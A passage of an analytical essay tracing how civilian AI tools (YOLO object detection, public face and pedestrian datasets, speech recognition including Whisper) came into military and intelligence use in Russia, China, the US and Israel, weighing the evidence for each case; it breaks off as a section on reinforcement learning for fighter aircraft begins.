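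In the CSIS report *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) makes the more specific claim that the V2U "reportedly runs a trained YOLOv5 neural network". If that is correct, YOLOv5 belongs on the highest rung, documented operational use, because the V2U has certainly flown in combat. The first indications of the V2U came in February 2025, so the lag would be under five years from the release of YOLOv5 and nearly ten from the original YOLO.

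The report that the Russian V2U drone runs YOLOv5 is plausible but unconfirmed. Bondar links to a YouTube video and to Ultralytics' documentation, which describes YOLOv5 in general and can't confirm what a particular drone runs. The description of the software is also odd. Bondar writes that it recognises vehicles and people by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification", but YOLOv5 does sort objects into classes, and it normally works on single images, without information about motion. The drone may combine YOLOv5 with a separate tracking program, or the wording may just be loose. In favour of the claim, Bondar mentions an analysis of software recovered from V2Us, so somebody has been able to check. It would also be surprising if no drone in this war ran some version of YOLO. Confirming that the V2U does would still require a published examination of the recovered files.

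The Lancet's AI may come from a different civilian product. A Lancet operator told an interviewer about an AI feature called "Ira" that takes over in the last part of an attack. CSIS matched this name to IRRA, software that ZALA Aero advertises for its civilian drones to detect fires, floods and faults in energy infrastructure. CSIS concludes that the Lancet and the civilian drones probably use the same software. A similar name and one interview are weak evidence, but the link is more plausible because the same company makes both kinds of drone.

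Some "AI drones" don't recognise objects. In mass-produced versions of the Molniya, a cheap Russian attack drone, the operator picks a target and the software follows it as a moving patch that stands out from its background, without identifying what it is. Counting every drone with machine vision as running YOLO-like software would therefore greatly exaggerate the detector's role.

### How well the drones work

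The most favourable figures come from the people who build and use the drones. Ukrainian interviewees told CSIS that autonomous navigation, including the final approach to a target, raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so that one or two drones could do the work of eight or nine. The figures are rough, since the study also describes a three- to fourfold improvement, which fits only if the earlier rate was near 20%. They mostly measure whether a drone still arrives after losing contact with its pilot. Success meant hitting within a "reasonable radius", and a person had usually chosen the target.

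The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (June 2025) found that neither side was using AI drones at scale. Footage from January 2024 showed a Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle, then veering off at the last moment and hitting a pile of debris. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it had trouble following moving targets. Both armies were turning to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, an old idea that defeats jamming without AI.

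The two accounts also give different ranges for target recognition. CSIS's interviewees put it at 1 km on average in combat and up to 2 km in ideal conditions, while the manufacturer said that the cameras on FPV drones couldn't recognise a target at 500 metres. Different cameras and aircraft could explain much of this gap, since the manufacturer also said that guidance normally worked on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. But the CSIS figures come partly from companies with products to sell, and a developer who admits that his technology is mediocre has less reason to exaggerate. CSIS's purchasing figures also support the more cautious view. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

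Since then the simpler kind of guidance has spread quickly. Bondar reports about 2,200 launches of the Molniya-2 in September 2025, against roughly 400 of the much more expensive Lancet, and writes that every mass-produced Molniya now has basic AI functions. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who advises the defence minister, says that Russia has put AI on its cheapest drone along the entire front. He thinks Ukraine began using AI to search reconnaissance images before Russia did but has fallen behind in putting it on attack drones. In Kurs' *Russia serially uses AI drones, Ukraine lags in scaling*, he estimates that Russia could extend the technology to thousands or even tens of thousands of drones. Beskrestnov wants Ukraine to move faster, so he has a reason to stress the threat, but the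 launch figures are consistent with his account.

It is harder to establish whether drones are choosing their own targets. Bondar's strongest evidence is that V2Us recovered by Ukrainian forces in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, while those recovered in October and November had no means of communication. Nobody could have been steering the later drones, and the report concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous weapon. The earlier CSIS study had found no full autonomy on the battlefield. The missing modems aren't quite proof, because a drone without one could also be flying to a place chosen before launch.

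Beskrestnov reported that in May 2025 seven V2Us circled above the village of Velykyi Burluk before diving towards cars and people in its marketplace. Bondar takes this as a sign that the group chose its own target after abandoning a planned mission. This is uncertain, because outsiders don't know what the plan was, and V2Us recovered in the following weeks still had modems through which, according to Calibre Defence, an operator could take over. If the software did pick the marketplace, either it failed to distinguish civilians from soldiers or someone had trained it to attack civilian vehicles. Soldiers near the front often travel in ordinary cars, which no detector can reliably tell from villagers' cars by appearance alone.

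Most recently, a Molniya drone struck a Ukrainian facility with only a camera and a computer on board, a combination previously seen only in the V2U. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* notes that no independent laboratory has confirmed which chip it used. Beskrestnov believes that Russia is using V2U flights to train its neural network, and that navigation, target selection and attack will become automatic. V2Us were flying 30 to 50 sorties a day as early as May 2025, so their developers have had many chances to learn from failures, but only if the video reaches them, and drones without a modem can't send it.

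## Face and person image datasets used by military researchers

Researchers must train a detector such as YOLO on labelled images before it can perform a new task. They could often download images of faces or pedestrians as freely as the code, and from 2016 some of those who did worked at military institutions. The most prominent of these institutions is China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which answers to the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body. The evidence that military researchers used these datasets is stronger than the evidence for YOLO in Russian drones, because the researchers named the datasets in their own papers.

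### What the datasets are for

A face recognition program turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers, often 128 of them, and then compares the lists. One common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two lists as vectors. The result is close to 1 when the lists are nearly proportional. If it exceeds a chosen threshold, the program classifies the two photographs as showing the same person. Training adjusts the network until it produces similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for photographs of different people. This requires photographs of a great many people, with several of each person at different ages and in different light.

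Person re-identification is the related task of following someone from one security camera to the next. The face is often too small to use, so the program relies on clothing and build.

Public datasets also let researchers compare systems by testing them on the same images. Large companies had their own collections. Harvey (2021), in *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created “In the Wild”*, cites reported figures of 200 million face images at Google and 500 million at Facebook, all closed to outsiders. Laboratories without such collections, whether at small universities or in armies, depended on public data.

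### Tracing datasets through citations

Adam Harvey, an American researcher and activist based in Berlin, and Jules LaPlace traced these datasets in a project called MegaPixels, later renamed Exposing.ai. They collected the papers that cited the paper introducing each dataset. They read these to check whether the authors must have downloaded the images, for instance to train or test a program, and excluded papers that only mentioned the dataset or borrowed a method. They then mapped the authors' institutions, as listed on each paper's first page, and looked for companies and military bodies among them.

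The manual check matters because researchers routinely cite datasets they have not used. The method still undercounts use, because Harvey and LaPlace excluded papers that used a model someone else had trained on the images and could not see unpublished work. A university's name is also weak evidence of a paper's purpose, since NUDT employs computer scientists who publish on ordinary academic problems. A confirmed case therefore counts as military research use, the second rung of the evidence ladder, and not as operational use.

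### Tracking students and counting heads

*Performance Measures and a Data Set for Multi-Target, Multi-Camera Tracking* (Ristani, Solera and colleagues, 2016) introduced Duke MTMC, 85 minutes of video from eight cameras on Duke University's campus, showing students walking between lectures. Five people spent a year marking who was where. The paper reports more than 2,700 individuals, but the published annotations cover only 1,812.

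The paper also proposed a new way to score trackers, using the example of airport security following a suspect. One tracker changes the suspect's identity number once and never corrects it, so it has the right number 67% of the time. Another changes the number seven times but has it right 83% of the time. Older measures counted the changes, so they ranked the first tracker higher. Ristani and colleagues measured how long the tracker had the right person, which ranks the second tracker higher.

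Surveillance was a stated use of Duke MTMC from the start, and the US Army Research Office paid for part of the work. The dataset still counts as a civilian advance because its makers published it for researchers in general, but it is at least as borderline a case as YOLO.

*Duke Multi-Target Multi-Camera Tracking Dataset* (Harvey, 2021) lists two 2018 NUDT papers that used the dataset to detect and track several moving objects at once, and a 2019 paper on re-identification from the Chinese army's Army Engineering University. University College London collaborated on one of the NUDT papers. The US Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, which funds research for American intelligence agencies, also supported or carried out work with the data. One 2018 paper appears on the list twice, under the Chinese surveillance company CloudWalk and under IARPA and IBM. Harvey severely criticizes the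 dataset but accepts that Chinese companies used it for the same technical reasons as American and European ones.

The Brainwash dataset consists of images from a webcam in a San Francisco café of the same name. Russell Stewart, Mykhaylo Andriluka and Andrew Ng of Stanford used it to train a program that finds people in crowded scenes. According to *Brainwash Dataset* (Harvey, 2021), it contains 11,917 images taken over three days in 2014, with 81,973 heads marked. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) used it in a 2016 paper on detecting heads, about a year after its release, and in a 2017 paper on discarding duplicate detections.

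Press coverage has often grouped Brainwash with face recognition. The Stanford Daily's *As facial recognition draws scrutiny nationwide, Stanford research raises questions* (2020) points out that the program finds heads and can't tell whose they are, and that most of the faces are blurred. Better head detection would be as useful to a shop counting its customers as to an army watching a crowd. Asked about the military users, a Stanford spokesman said the university does not track how research materials are used once they are public.

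### A military university improves Microsoft's data

Guo, Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft Research released about ten million photographs of 100,000 people in *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016). They wanted programs that could recognise a million celebrities, and suggested using them for image captioning and news video analysis. According to *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)* (Harvey, 2021), the dataset's "celebrities" included 798 people whose biographies described them as journalists, as well as critics of surveillance such as the security expert Bruce Schneier.

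Microsoft had taken the pictures in its face dataset straight from search engine results, so many had the wrong name attached. *A Community Detection Approach to Cleaning Extremely Large Face Database* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to correct this. The team, from NUDT and the University of South China, downloaded the dataset from Microsoft's website. For each name, their program compared every pair of photographs by cosine similarity, linked the similar ones and kept the large clusters. A guitarist could have separate clusters for youth and old age, while a stranger's photograph would usually be left on its own. The program then tried to match each discarded picture to somebody else in the collection.

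Cleaning the dataset took 76 hours on one desktop computer and left about 6.5 million images, roughly 97% of them correctly labelled. A recognition program trained on the cleaned set scored 99.67% on a standard test, against 99.40% with the original. Jin and colleagues used Google's TensorFlow and a free face recognition project from GitHub, and they published their cleaned list, which gave civilian researchers a better dataset. The paper mentions no military application, but it is unusually direct evidence that military researchers used the dataset, less than two years after its release.

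Microsoft researchers also worked with NUDT. The Irish Times' *Microsoft worked with Chinese military university on AI* (2019), a Financial Times story, counted three joint papers from 2018. One joint project used MS-Celeb photographs to infer a scene's lighting from the highlights on a face, which Harvey thinks could help with three-dimensional face recognition. A Microsoft spokesman said the research complied with American and local laws, according to the South China Morning Post's *Microsoft’s AI research with Chinese military university fuels concerns*.

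### MegaFace and the download requests

By 2015, the best programs had near-perfect scores on the usual test, Labeled Faces in the Wild, which had only 13,000 photographs. Researchers at the University of Washington introduced a harder test in *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015), in which a program has to find the right person among up to a million "distractors", photographs of strangers from Flickr. *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, 2017) added a training set with photographs of about 672,000 people, so that teams could compete using the same data.

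The evidence linking MegaFace to military organisations comes from the university's download records, which New York Times reporter Kashmir Hill obtained through a public records request. *MegaFace* (Harvey, 2021) cites her newspaper's finding that the American defence contractor Northrop Grumman and In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm, were among those who downloaded the dataset. Harvey also found requests from IARPA, the Military Technical Academy in Bucharest, the Turkish police and Hoan Ton-That, chief executive of the face search company Clearview AI.

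In his essay, Harvey writes that Northrop Grumman and others "used" MegaFace, but the records establish only that they were interested in the dataset and, where the download succeeded, that they had it. The records don't give a purpose. A company might download a dataset to test a product, to see what competitors were doing, or for an employee who never opened it. In-Q-Tel had little need of MegaFace to get the photographs, because its own laboratory had helped compile the collection of 100 million Flickr items from which the Washington team took them.

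### After the withdrawals

Duke MTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were taken down in the spring of 2019 and Brainwash in June, after Harvey and the Financial Times publicised who was using them. The University of Washington stopped distributing MegaFace, the fourth dataset, a year later. A creator of Duke MTMC apologised and admitted breaking the terms of the university's ethics approval. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over". *Brainwash dataset* (Stewart, 2015) now has a note on Stanford's site that the depositor asked for the data to be removed.

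For *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan sampled 20% of the papers citing Duke MTMC, MS-Celeb-1M or datasets derived from them. In sampled papers from 2020, the year after the withdrawals, they found 73 uses of the Duke data and 54 of the Microsoft data, which suggests totals of roughly 365 and 270 for that year. All but one of the 73 Duke cases involved a derivative, usually a version cropped for re-identification that other people still hosted. The complete MS-Celeb-1M was available on a file-sharing site, and 20 GitHub repositories offered models trained on it.

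The licences would not have prevented military use. Duke and Microsoft had both barred commercial use of their datasets, but Peng and colleagues note that government use isn't commercial. Their counts don't separate military users from others, so they can't show whether China's National University of Defense Technology, which already had the Microsoft images on its own computers, stopped using the datasets.

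The data still circulate. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) lists MS-Celeb-1M as officially unavailable but warns that people often redistribute such datasets online. *FunFace* (2026) reports results from a program trained on MS-Celeb images, but notes the withdrawal and encourages others to use alternatives where they can. *How Private is Private?* (2026) builds a new privacy benchmark partly from MegaFace and a dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M.

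### Datasets made for intelligence agencies

The IARPA Janus Benchmarks (IJB) are a useful comparison because they were never civilian. IARPA commissioned them for Janus, its programme to improve face recognition for intelligence analysts. The tests in *IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset* imitate operational tasks, including searches of surveillance video. The third set, IJB-C, has pictures of 3,531 people, according to *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (Harvey and LaPlace, 2021). One of them is Jillian York, a digital rights campaigner, who learned of it from Harvey. The contractor, Noblis, took the Creative Commons-licensed pictures from sources such as YouTube and Flickr.

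The Irish Times' *Who's using your face?* (2019), another Financial Times investigation, reports that an academic from NUDT, a Chinese military university, took part in a 2018 project that used IJB-A to analyse people in crowds. IJB-A was the first Janus set, produced with the help of American intelligence money. The project's stated applications included re-identification and the study of group behaviour. Researchers had to apply for IJB-C, and if the same was true of IJB-A, a partner institution may have applied.

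IARPA knew what face recognition was for and still shared its data, presumably because it wanted as many good laboratories as possible working on its problem. This weakens the idea that civilian researchers were careless in a way that a security agency would not have been. Civilian researchers also built some datasets with military and intelligence funding. At the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, researchers with money from IARPA, the Navy and Special Operations Command photographed more than 1,700 students and staff without their knowledge, using a long lens from an office window. The pictures went into a public benchmark.

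Governments also supplied some of the faces. *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, Harvey's study of 30 datasets with 24 million photographs, found that 8,428 of the photographs came from embassies' Flickr accounts, most of them American.

### Face recognition in Ukraine and Gaza

In March 2022, Reuters reported that Ukraine's defence ministry had begun using face recognition software from Clearview AI, whose customers until then were mainly American police forces. The company had copied billions of photographs from the web, including some two billion from the Russian social network VKontakte. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's digital minister, confirmed that officials were using the software to identify dead Russian soldiers and find their families. By November 2023, according to TIME, more than 1,500 officials in 18 Ukrainian agencies had access and had identified over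 230,000 Russians.

Ton-That's request for MegaFace is the only documented connection between Ukraine's use of Clearview and the four datasets, and it is weak. Clearview identifies a soldier by finding a matching picture in its own collection, so the VKontakte photographs matter most. MegaFace could only have helped to train or test the matching program. The request does not show that Clearview used MegaFace for either purpose, or that the version Ukraine received retained anything learned from it.

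The New York Times reported in March 2024, citing unnamed Israeli officers and officials, that Israel's army began using face recognition in Gaza in late 2023, at first to look for hostages. The system used software from the Israeli company Corsight, which worked poorly on grainy footage and partly hidden faces, and it sometimes marked civilians as wanted Hamas members. Soldiers detained the Palestinian poet Mosab Abu Toha at a checkpoint after the system picked him out, and he said they beat him before releasing him two days later.

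The officers supplemented Corsight with Google Photos, a free photo-sorting service. They uploaded photographs of people they knew of and used the service to find the same faces in other images. Google replied that the product does not identify unknown people, which is true but doesn't rule out this use, since the army supplied the names. If the officers' account is right, Google Photos belongs on the highest rung, documented operational use, with a lag of just over eight years from its release in 2015. There is no such evidence for the four research datasets. Some of their images may have helped to train a program that soldiers now use, but companies seldom publish their training data, and a finished model doesn't come with a list of its training images.

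## Speech recognition and the interception of calls

The Pentagon funded speech recognition research from the 1970s, whereas civilian researchers built most of the well-known face datasets before military laboratories downloaded them. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, was running speech-to-text software by about 1999. Companies such as OpenAI later trained better systems on recordings from the web. Israel's army, the best-documented recent military customer, bought transcription and translation from Microsoft as cloud services.

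### From sound to searchable text

A speech recognition program cuts a recording into overlapping slices, each a few hundredths of a second long, and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. It can use these measurements to estimate which speech sounds the recording contains. In keyword spotting, an analyst types a word, and the program converts it into a sequence of sounds and looks for stretches of the recording that match. This doesn't require a transcript, so the program can find a surname that isn't in any dictionary.

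Full transcription is harder because many word sequences sound alike. For decades, the standard method was to choose the text that gave the largest value of

P(sound | text) × P(text)

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. The second is the probability that anyone would say them, which engineers estimated from large collections of text. Neural networks initially improved the estimate of the first factor and later took over the whole calculation, so a single network can now predict each word from the sound and the preceding words.

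Researchers usually report mistakes as a word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) / words actually spoken

Word error rate gives every word equal weight. A program that drops "not" from a ten-word sentence has an error rate of 10%, the same as if it had dropped "the".

An agency can use a transcript full of mistakes to choose which recordings a person should listen to. Thomas Drake, who worked at the NSA until 2008 and later became a whistleblower, told The Intercept that after the September 11 attacks the agency was collecting far more calls than its staff could listen to. He said that even an imperfect transcript helped: "I can search against it."

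Suppose a program recognises a word 60% of the time, and a caller says it three times. If the three attempts are independent, the chance of catching the word at least once is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The true figure would be lower, because a bad line or an unfamiliar accent tends to spoil all three. Some recordings will also be flagged by mistake. If a system processes a million recordings a day and one in a thousand produces a false match, analysts get 1,000 useless calls, which is still far fewer than a million.

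### DARPA's money and the NSA's tools

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has openly funded academic and commercial speech research since the early 1970s. GCHQ, the NSA's British partner, called DARPA's evaluation programme "the main driving force behind technology improvements in the field" in a 2009 assessment that The Intercept published, and wrote that the NSA did much to steer it. GCHQ also complained that the evaluation results weren't public. A later DARPA programme, RATS, dealt with noisy and degraded speech. In 2011 IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, announced Babel, a programme to develop speech recognition that engineers could quickly adapt to any language.

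Given this history, measuring the lag from civilian release to military use makes sense only for particular products, not for the field as a whole.

The NSA's own tools became public in May 2015, when The Intercept reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The agency introduced its first voice-search tool, RHINEHART, in 2004. Analysts could use it to search incoming calls or months of stored ones. According to a 2006 memo, counterterrorism analysts searched for place names and words such as "detonator". Persian-speaking analysts searched for "negotiations" or "America" and found a call in which an Iranian target discussed the formation of a new Iraqi government.

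By then the NSA was already introducing a successor, VoiceRT, first in Baghdad. Its designers intended it to index a million "cuts", or pieces of intercepted speech, a day. In 2011 and 2012 the agency replaced VoiceRT with a system apparently called SPIRITFIRE, which could handle more data and also transcribe dialogue.

The NSA had speech recognition programs before RHINEHART. According to GCHQ's assessment, the NSA had been running Byblos, a speech-to-text system from the research company BBN, for at least ten years, and "initially they also had Dragon". Dragon is a name best known from dictation software for homes and offices. This is the closest the published documents come to showing a civilian speech product inside the NSA, but GCHQ did not give the version or what it was used for. To improve its systems, the agency also invested heavily in transcribing its own intercepts, in English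 and a growing number of other languages, which gave it recordings that no civilian laboratory could get.

Technology also moved from the NSA to the commercial market. According to The Intercept, a version of the agency's program for transcribing and translating foreign news broadcasts was on sale by 2015.

### What the Snowden documents leave open

The documents are strong evidence of operational use, the highest rung of the evidence ladder, because NSA staff wrote them for colleagues and gave names, dates and places. They are much weaker evidence of how well the tools worked, because the success stories come from memos promoting the technology inside the agency, and The Intercept's account of them includes no error rates. In Iraq, voice search was part of a larger system, the Real Time Regional Gateway, which got credit for helping to break up insurgent networks. That system also drew on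 text messages and emails, so the credit it received doesn't show how much voice search contributed.

In 2015 Dan Kaufman, who ran DARPA's information office, said that automatically transcribing phone conversations was "super hard" and that "we are not very good at that". His statement is consistent with the memos, since finding one word somewhere in a call is much easier than transcribing the whole call correctly.

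The documents also don't show how widely the NSA used these tools on Americans' calls, so former officials and outside experts could only infer it. Drake treated the lack of public discussion as a clue: "You're seeing a black hole." He had seen the software at work, so his account of why the agency wanted it deserves weight. But his argument from silence is weak, because intelligence agencies keep quiet about minor programmes as well as important ones. Robert Litt, then the intelligence agencies' chief lawyer, would not acknowledge that the techniques existed, although a 2011 NSA guide had listed the mere existence of its speech-to-text models as unclassified.

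### Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper, an open-weight model, in September 2022. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts, compared with about 1,000 hours in a typical academic dataset. The supervision was "weak" because nobody had checked most of the transcripts. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes from Whisper's results that large and varied data can substitute for carefully prepared data.

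The team removed the worst transcripts. One written entirely in capitals, for example, was probably the output of another speech recognition program, and training on it would have taught Whisper to imitate that program's output. They also discarded recordings whose language didn't match the transcript, unless the transcript was in English, and kept those as examples of translation. The final collection included 117,000 hours of speech in 96 languages other than English and 125,000 hours of foreign speech with English text. During training, the network received 30 seconds of sound at a time and learned to predict the text. The resulting model can identify a language, transcribe it and translate it into English.

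Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with an earlier model, wav2vec 2.0, that did equally well on recordings of people reading books aloud. These are the word error rates in percent:

| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech) | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Phone calls (Switchboard) | 28.3 | 13.8 |
| Phone calls (CallHome) | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Dinner parties (CHiME-6) | 65.8 | 25.5 |

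Whisper made about half as many mistakes on phone calls, although Radford and colleagues had not trained it on these test collections. This accuracy is useful both to companies that record customer calls and to intelligence agencies. In other languages, accuracy depended heavily on the amount of training audio, and the error rate roughly halved for every 16-fold increase. Whisper did worse than this trend in some languages, including Hebrew.

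OpenAI said it released Whisper to support further research on speech processing. In the *Model Card*, it expected people to use Whisper for accessibility tools but warned that cheap transcription "could enable more actors to build capable surveillance technologies" or expand existing surveillance. The warning is more specific than Redmon's about object detectors, though it doesn't mention armed forces.

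The most detailed published evidence of a military buying this kind of service concerns Israel's army, and it doesn't establish that the army used Whisper. Purchase records are a poor guide to Whisper's use because it is an open-weight model, which nobody has to buy.

### Russian radio before Whisper

Automatic eavesdropping on a battlefield was possible without Whisper. Primer, a US company that sells AI to intelligence analysts, tested its software on recordings of Russian soldiers talking over unencrypted radio in Ukraine in early March 2022. Primer's *A New Era of Warfare* (2022) describes the steps. The company took audio from radio receivers that stream over the internet, reduced the noise and filtered out music and speakers of other languages. Its programs then transcribed the Russian, translated it into English, summarised the conversations and picked out orders, place names and mentions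 of military equipment.

In an afternoon, Primer found reports of heavy fire and lost tanks, and orders to retreat. It was fairly open about its programs' weaknesses. The equipment program did not recognise "helis" as a word for helicopters, the location program had not been trained to recognise map coordinates, and the summaries were worse because soldiers often repeat their call signs on the radio.

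Primer ran this demonstration on publicly available audio, using a product it had already designed for national security customers. Neither Primer nor Wired's *As Russia Plots Its Next Move, an AI Listens to the Chatter* (2022) showed that Ukrainian forces received the results, and Wired could not establish whether Ukrainian troops had intercepted the conversation themselves. The test does show that a commercial supplier could link transcription, translation and search about six months before OpenAI released Whisper.

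### Israel's army as a Microsoft customer

In August 2023, Israel's army began buying access to OpenAI's GPT-4 language model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI had released the model five months earlier, and the company's terms still barred military use. *Leaked documents expose deep ties between Israeli army and Microsoft*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, the Hebrew-language site Local Call and the Guardian, describes the purchases based on leaked records. In the first year of the war in Gaza, translation made up about half of the AI services that the defence ministry bought from Microsoft, and GPT-4 about a quarter. The rest included an unnamed speech-to-text tool and a program for analysing documents.

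The records do not show what each unit did with these services. About a third of the purchases were for systems cut off from the internet, which makes intelligence or combat use more likely than office work. Two sources in Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, confirmed that military intelligence had bought Azure storage and AI services for gathering intelligence.

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025) cites internal data showing heavy use of transcription, translation and OpenAI models after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023. An Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the army used Azure to compile material from mass surveillance, including phone calls, texts and audio messages, which it transcribed and translated. He could search this material for people giving each other directions, for instance, and the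 army could then use its own AI systems to identify the places they meant.

This evidence, together with Microsoft's later confirmation that it sold translation services to the ministry, puts commercial transcription and translation on the highest rung, documented operational use. GPT-4 is on the third rung because there are purchase records but no description of a particular task. The evidence for Whisper is weaker still, because AP could not determine which OpenAI models the army had used and mentioned Whisper only as an example of a transcription model with known faults. The unnamed speech-to-text tool could have been Microsoft's own, since the company sold speech recognition long before Whisper existed.

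The two investigations also give different figures for how much the army's use of AI grew. By March 2024, it was 64 times the pre-war level according to +972 Magazine and nearly 200 times according to AP. The outlets chose different starting periods, which may explain some of the gap. Neither figure shows how much AI the army used, and a small starting amount can produce a large multiple.

### What a wrong word can cost

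Mistakes that hardly matter in a search can be disastrous when an officer relies on a single sentence. One Israeli intelligence officer told AP he knew of cases in which the army got a target wrong because software had mistranslated Arabic into Hebrew. AP did not report how many cases there were or whether anyone died as a result.

Whisper can't have produced those translations by itself, because OpenAI trained it to translate only into English. It could at most have supplied an Arabic transcript to another program. Each step adds mistakes. If 85% of sentences are transcribed correctly and 90% of those are then translated correctly, only about 77% are right at the end.

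Some speech models also invent text. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper can transcribe things nobody said, including violent remarks. This is probably because the network learned to produce likely text, so when the audio provides little information, it may produce plausible text instead. During development, Radford and colleagues noticed a milder version of this problem. Whisper kept adding plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many web transcripts include names, and they had to train it further to stop this. In an intercepted call, a fluent invented threat would be more dangerous than gibberish, because a reader would be more likely to believe it.

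As a safeguard, an Arabic speaker is supposed to check the translations. But listening to the original audio takes an extra step, and the army bought these tools because there were too many calls for people to hear. The army told AP that AI tools produce targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that analysts examine the targets independently with senior officers. It declined to answer AP's detailed questions about commercial AI products.

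### The stored calls of Unit 8200

The number of calls the army was keeping helps explain its need for automatic transcription. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then head of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for storing the unit's data in a separate area of Azure, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. Until then the unit could store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinians it considered suspects, but with Azure it began storing the calls of millions. Several Israeli sources described the ambition as "a million calls an hour".

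Leaked documents suggest that by July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Listening to that much audio would take 100,000 people a full working year. The documents don't show how much of the data belonged to Unit 8200, so the real number of hours of calls was probably lower.

Three intelligence sources said that the unit's collection had helped plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Sources also said it had prevented attacks on Israelis. An officer who had served in the West Bank said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the stored material for an excuse. Cloud storage isn't a machine learning advance, and the evidence for these uses doesn't show which software, if any, transcribed the calls.

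Microsoft denied knowing that the unit was storing civilians' phone conversations, and said that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. One intelligence source found this hard to believe, because the unit had told Microsoft's Israeli staff that it was running out of space for audio files. The army denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on "the storage or processing of data", but Microsoft's own investigation soon cast serious doubt on that denial.

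### Microsoft cuts off some services

In May 2025, after AP's story and protests by employees, Microsoft (2025) announced that the first of its two investigations had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It confirmed selling the defence ministry Azure AI services, including translation, but admitted that it couldn't see what customers did with software on their own servers. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, the review cleared the company partly because the best-informed employees had told reviewers the least. The general manager of Microsoft Israel later left, along with other senior staff.

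The Guardian's story on the stored calls appeared on August 6, and Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On September 25, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the story, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith explained in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had therefore disabled specific storage and AI services for one unit. According to sources cited in *Israel/OPT* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit was 8200, and Microsoft had found it in breach of the terms of service.

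The review relied on Microsoft's business records, because the company refuses to read customers' data in such investigations. Smith thanked the Guardian for information that Microsoft could not have obtained under its privacy commitments. The supplier of a hosted service can therefore stop a military customer from using it, which OpenAI can't do with Whisper, but Microsoft acted only after a leak and seven weeks of public pressure.

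In June 2026 Microsoft closed the matter with its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which left the findings unchanged. The company promised more thorough human rights checks before signing national security contracts, a review of how it manages employees with foreign security clearances, and a new channel for staff to report concerns. It still supplies the Israeli defence ministry with Azure AI services, including translation. Nobody involved in the investigation examined the military's data, so the public still doesn't know whether the disabled AI services had processed any recordings, or which ones.

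The cut-off may have done little harm to Unit 8200. Israeli military officials told local news outlets that the unit had expected it and had backed up its data, according to Lawfare. The officials had reason to play down the damage, but Microsoft also cites public reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud platform. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reports that the restrictions have complicated an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the October 7 attack, whose lawyers are contesting the authentication of six recordings.

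## Reinforcement learning: from game-playing programs to fighter aircraft

Reinforcement learning produces programs that choose actions, such as moves in a video game or movements of an aircraft's controls, whereas object detectors and speech recognisers produce information for somebody else to act on. In 2018 and 2019, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and at DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, published two new ideas for training such programs, which they tested on simulated robots and a strategy game. By August 2020, American military contractors had used both ideas in simulated dogfights. Some of the same contractors have since put AI in control of real fighters, but they have published much less about how they trained it.

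### Reward, policy and self-play

A reinforcement learning program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is usually a neural network that takes in the state and produces a probability for each possible action. The policy starts out nearly random, and training software adjusts the network to make actions that lead to high rewards more likely. The aim is the highest total reward over a whole game or flight, so an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later.

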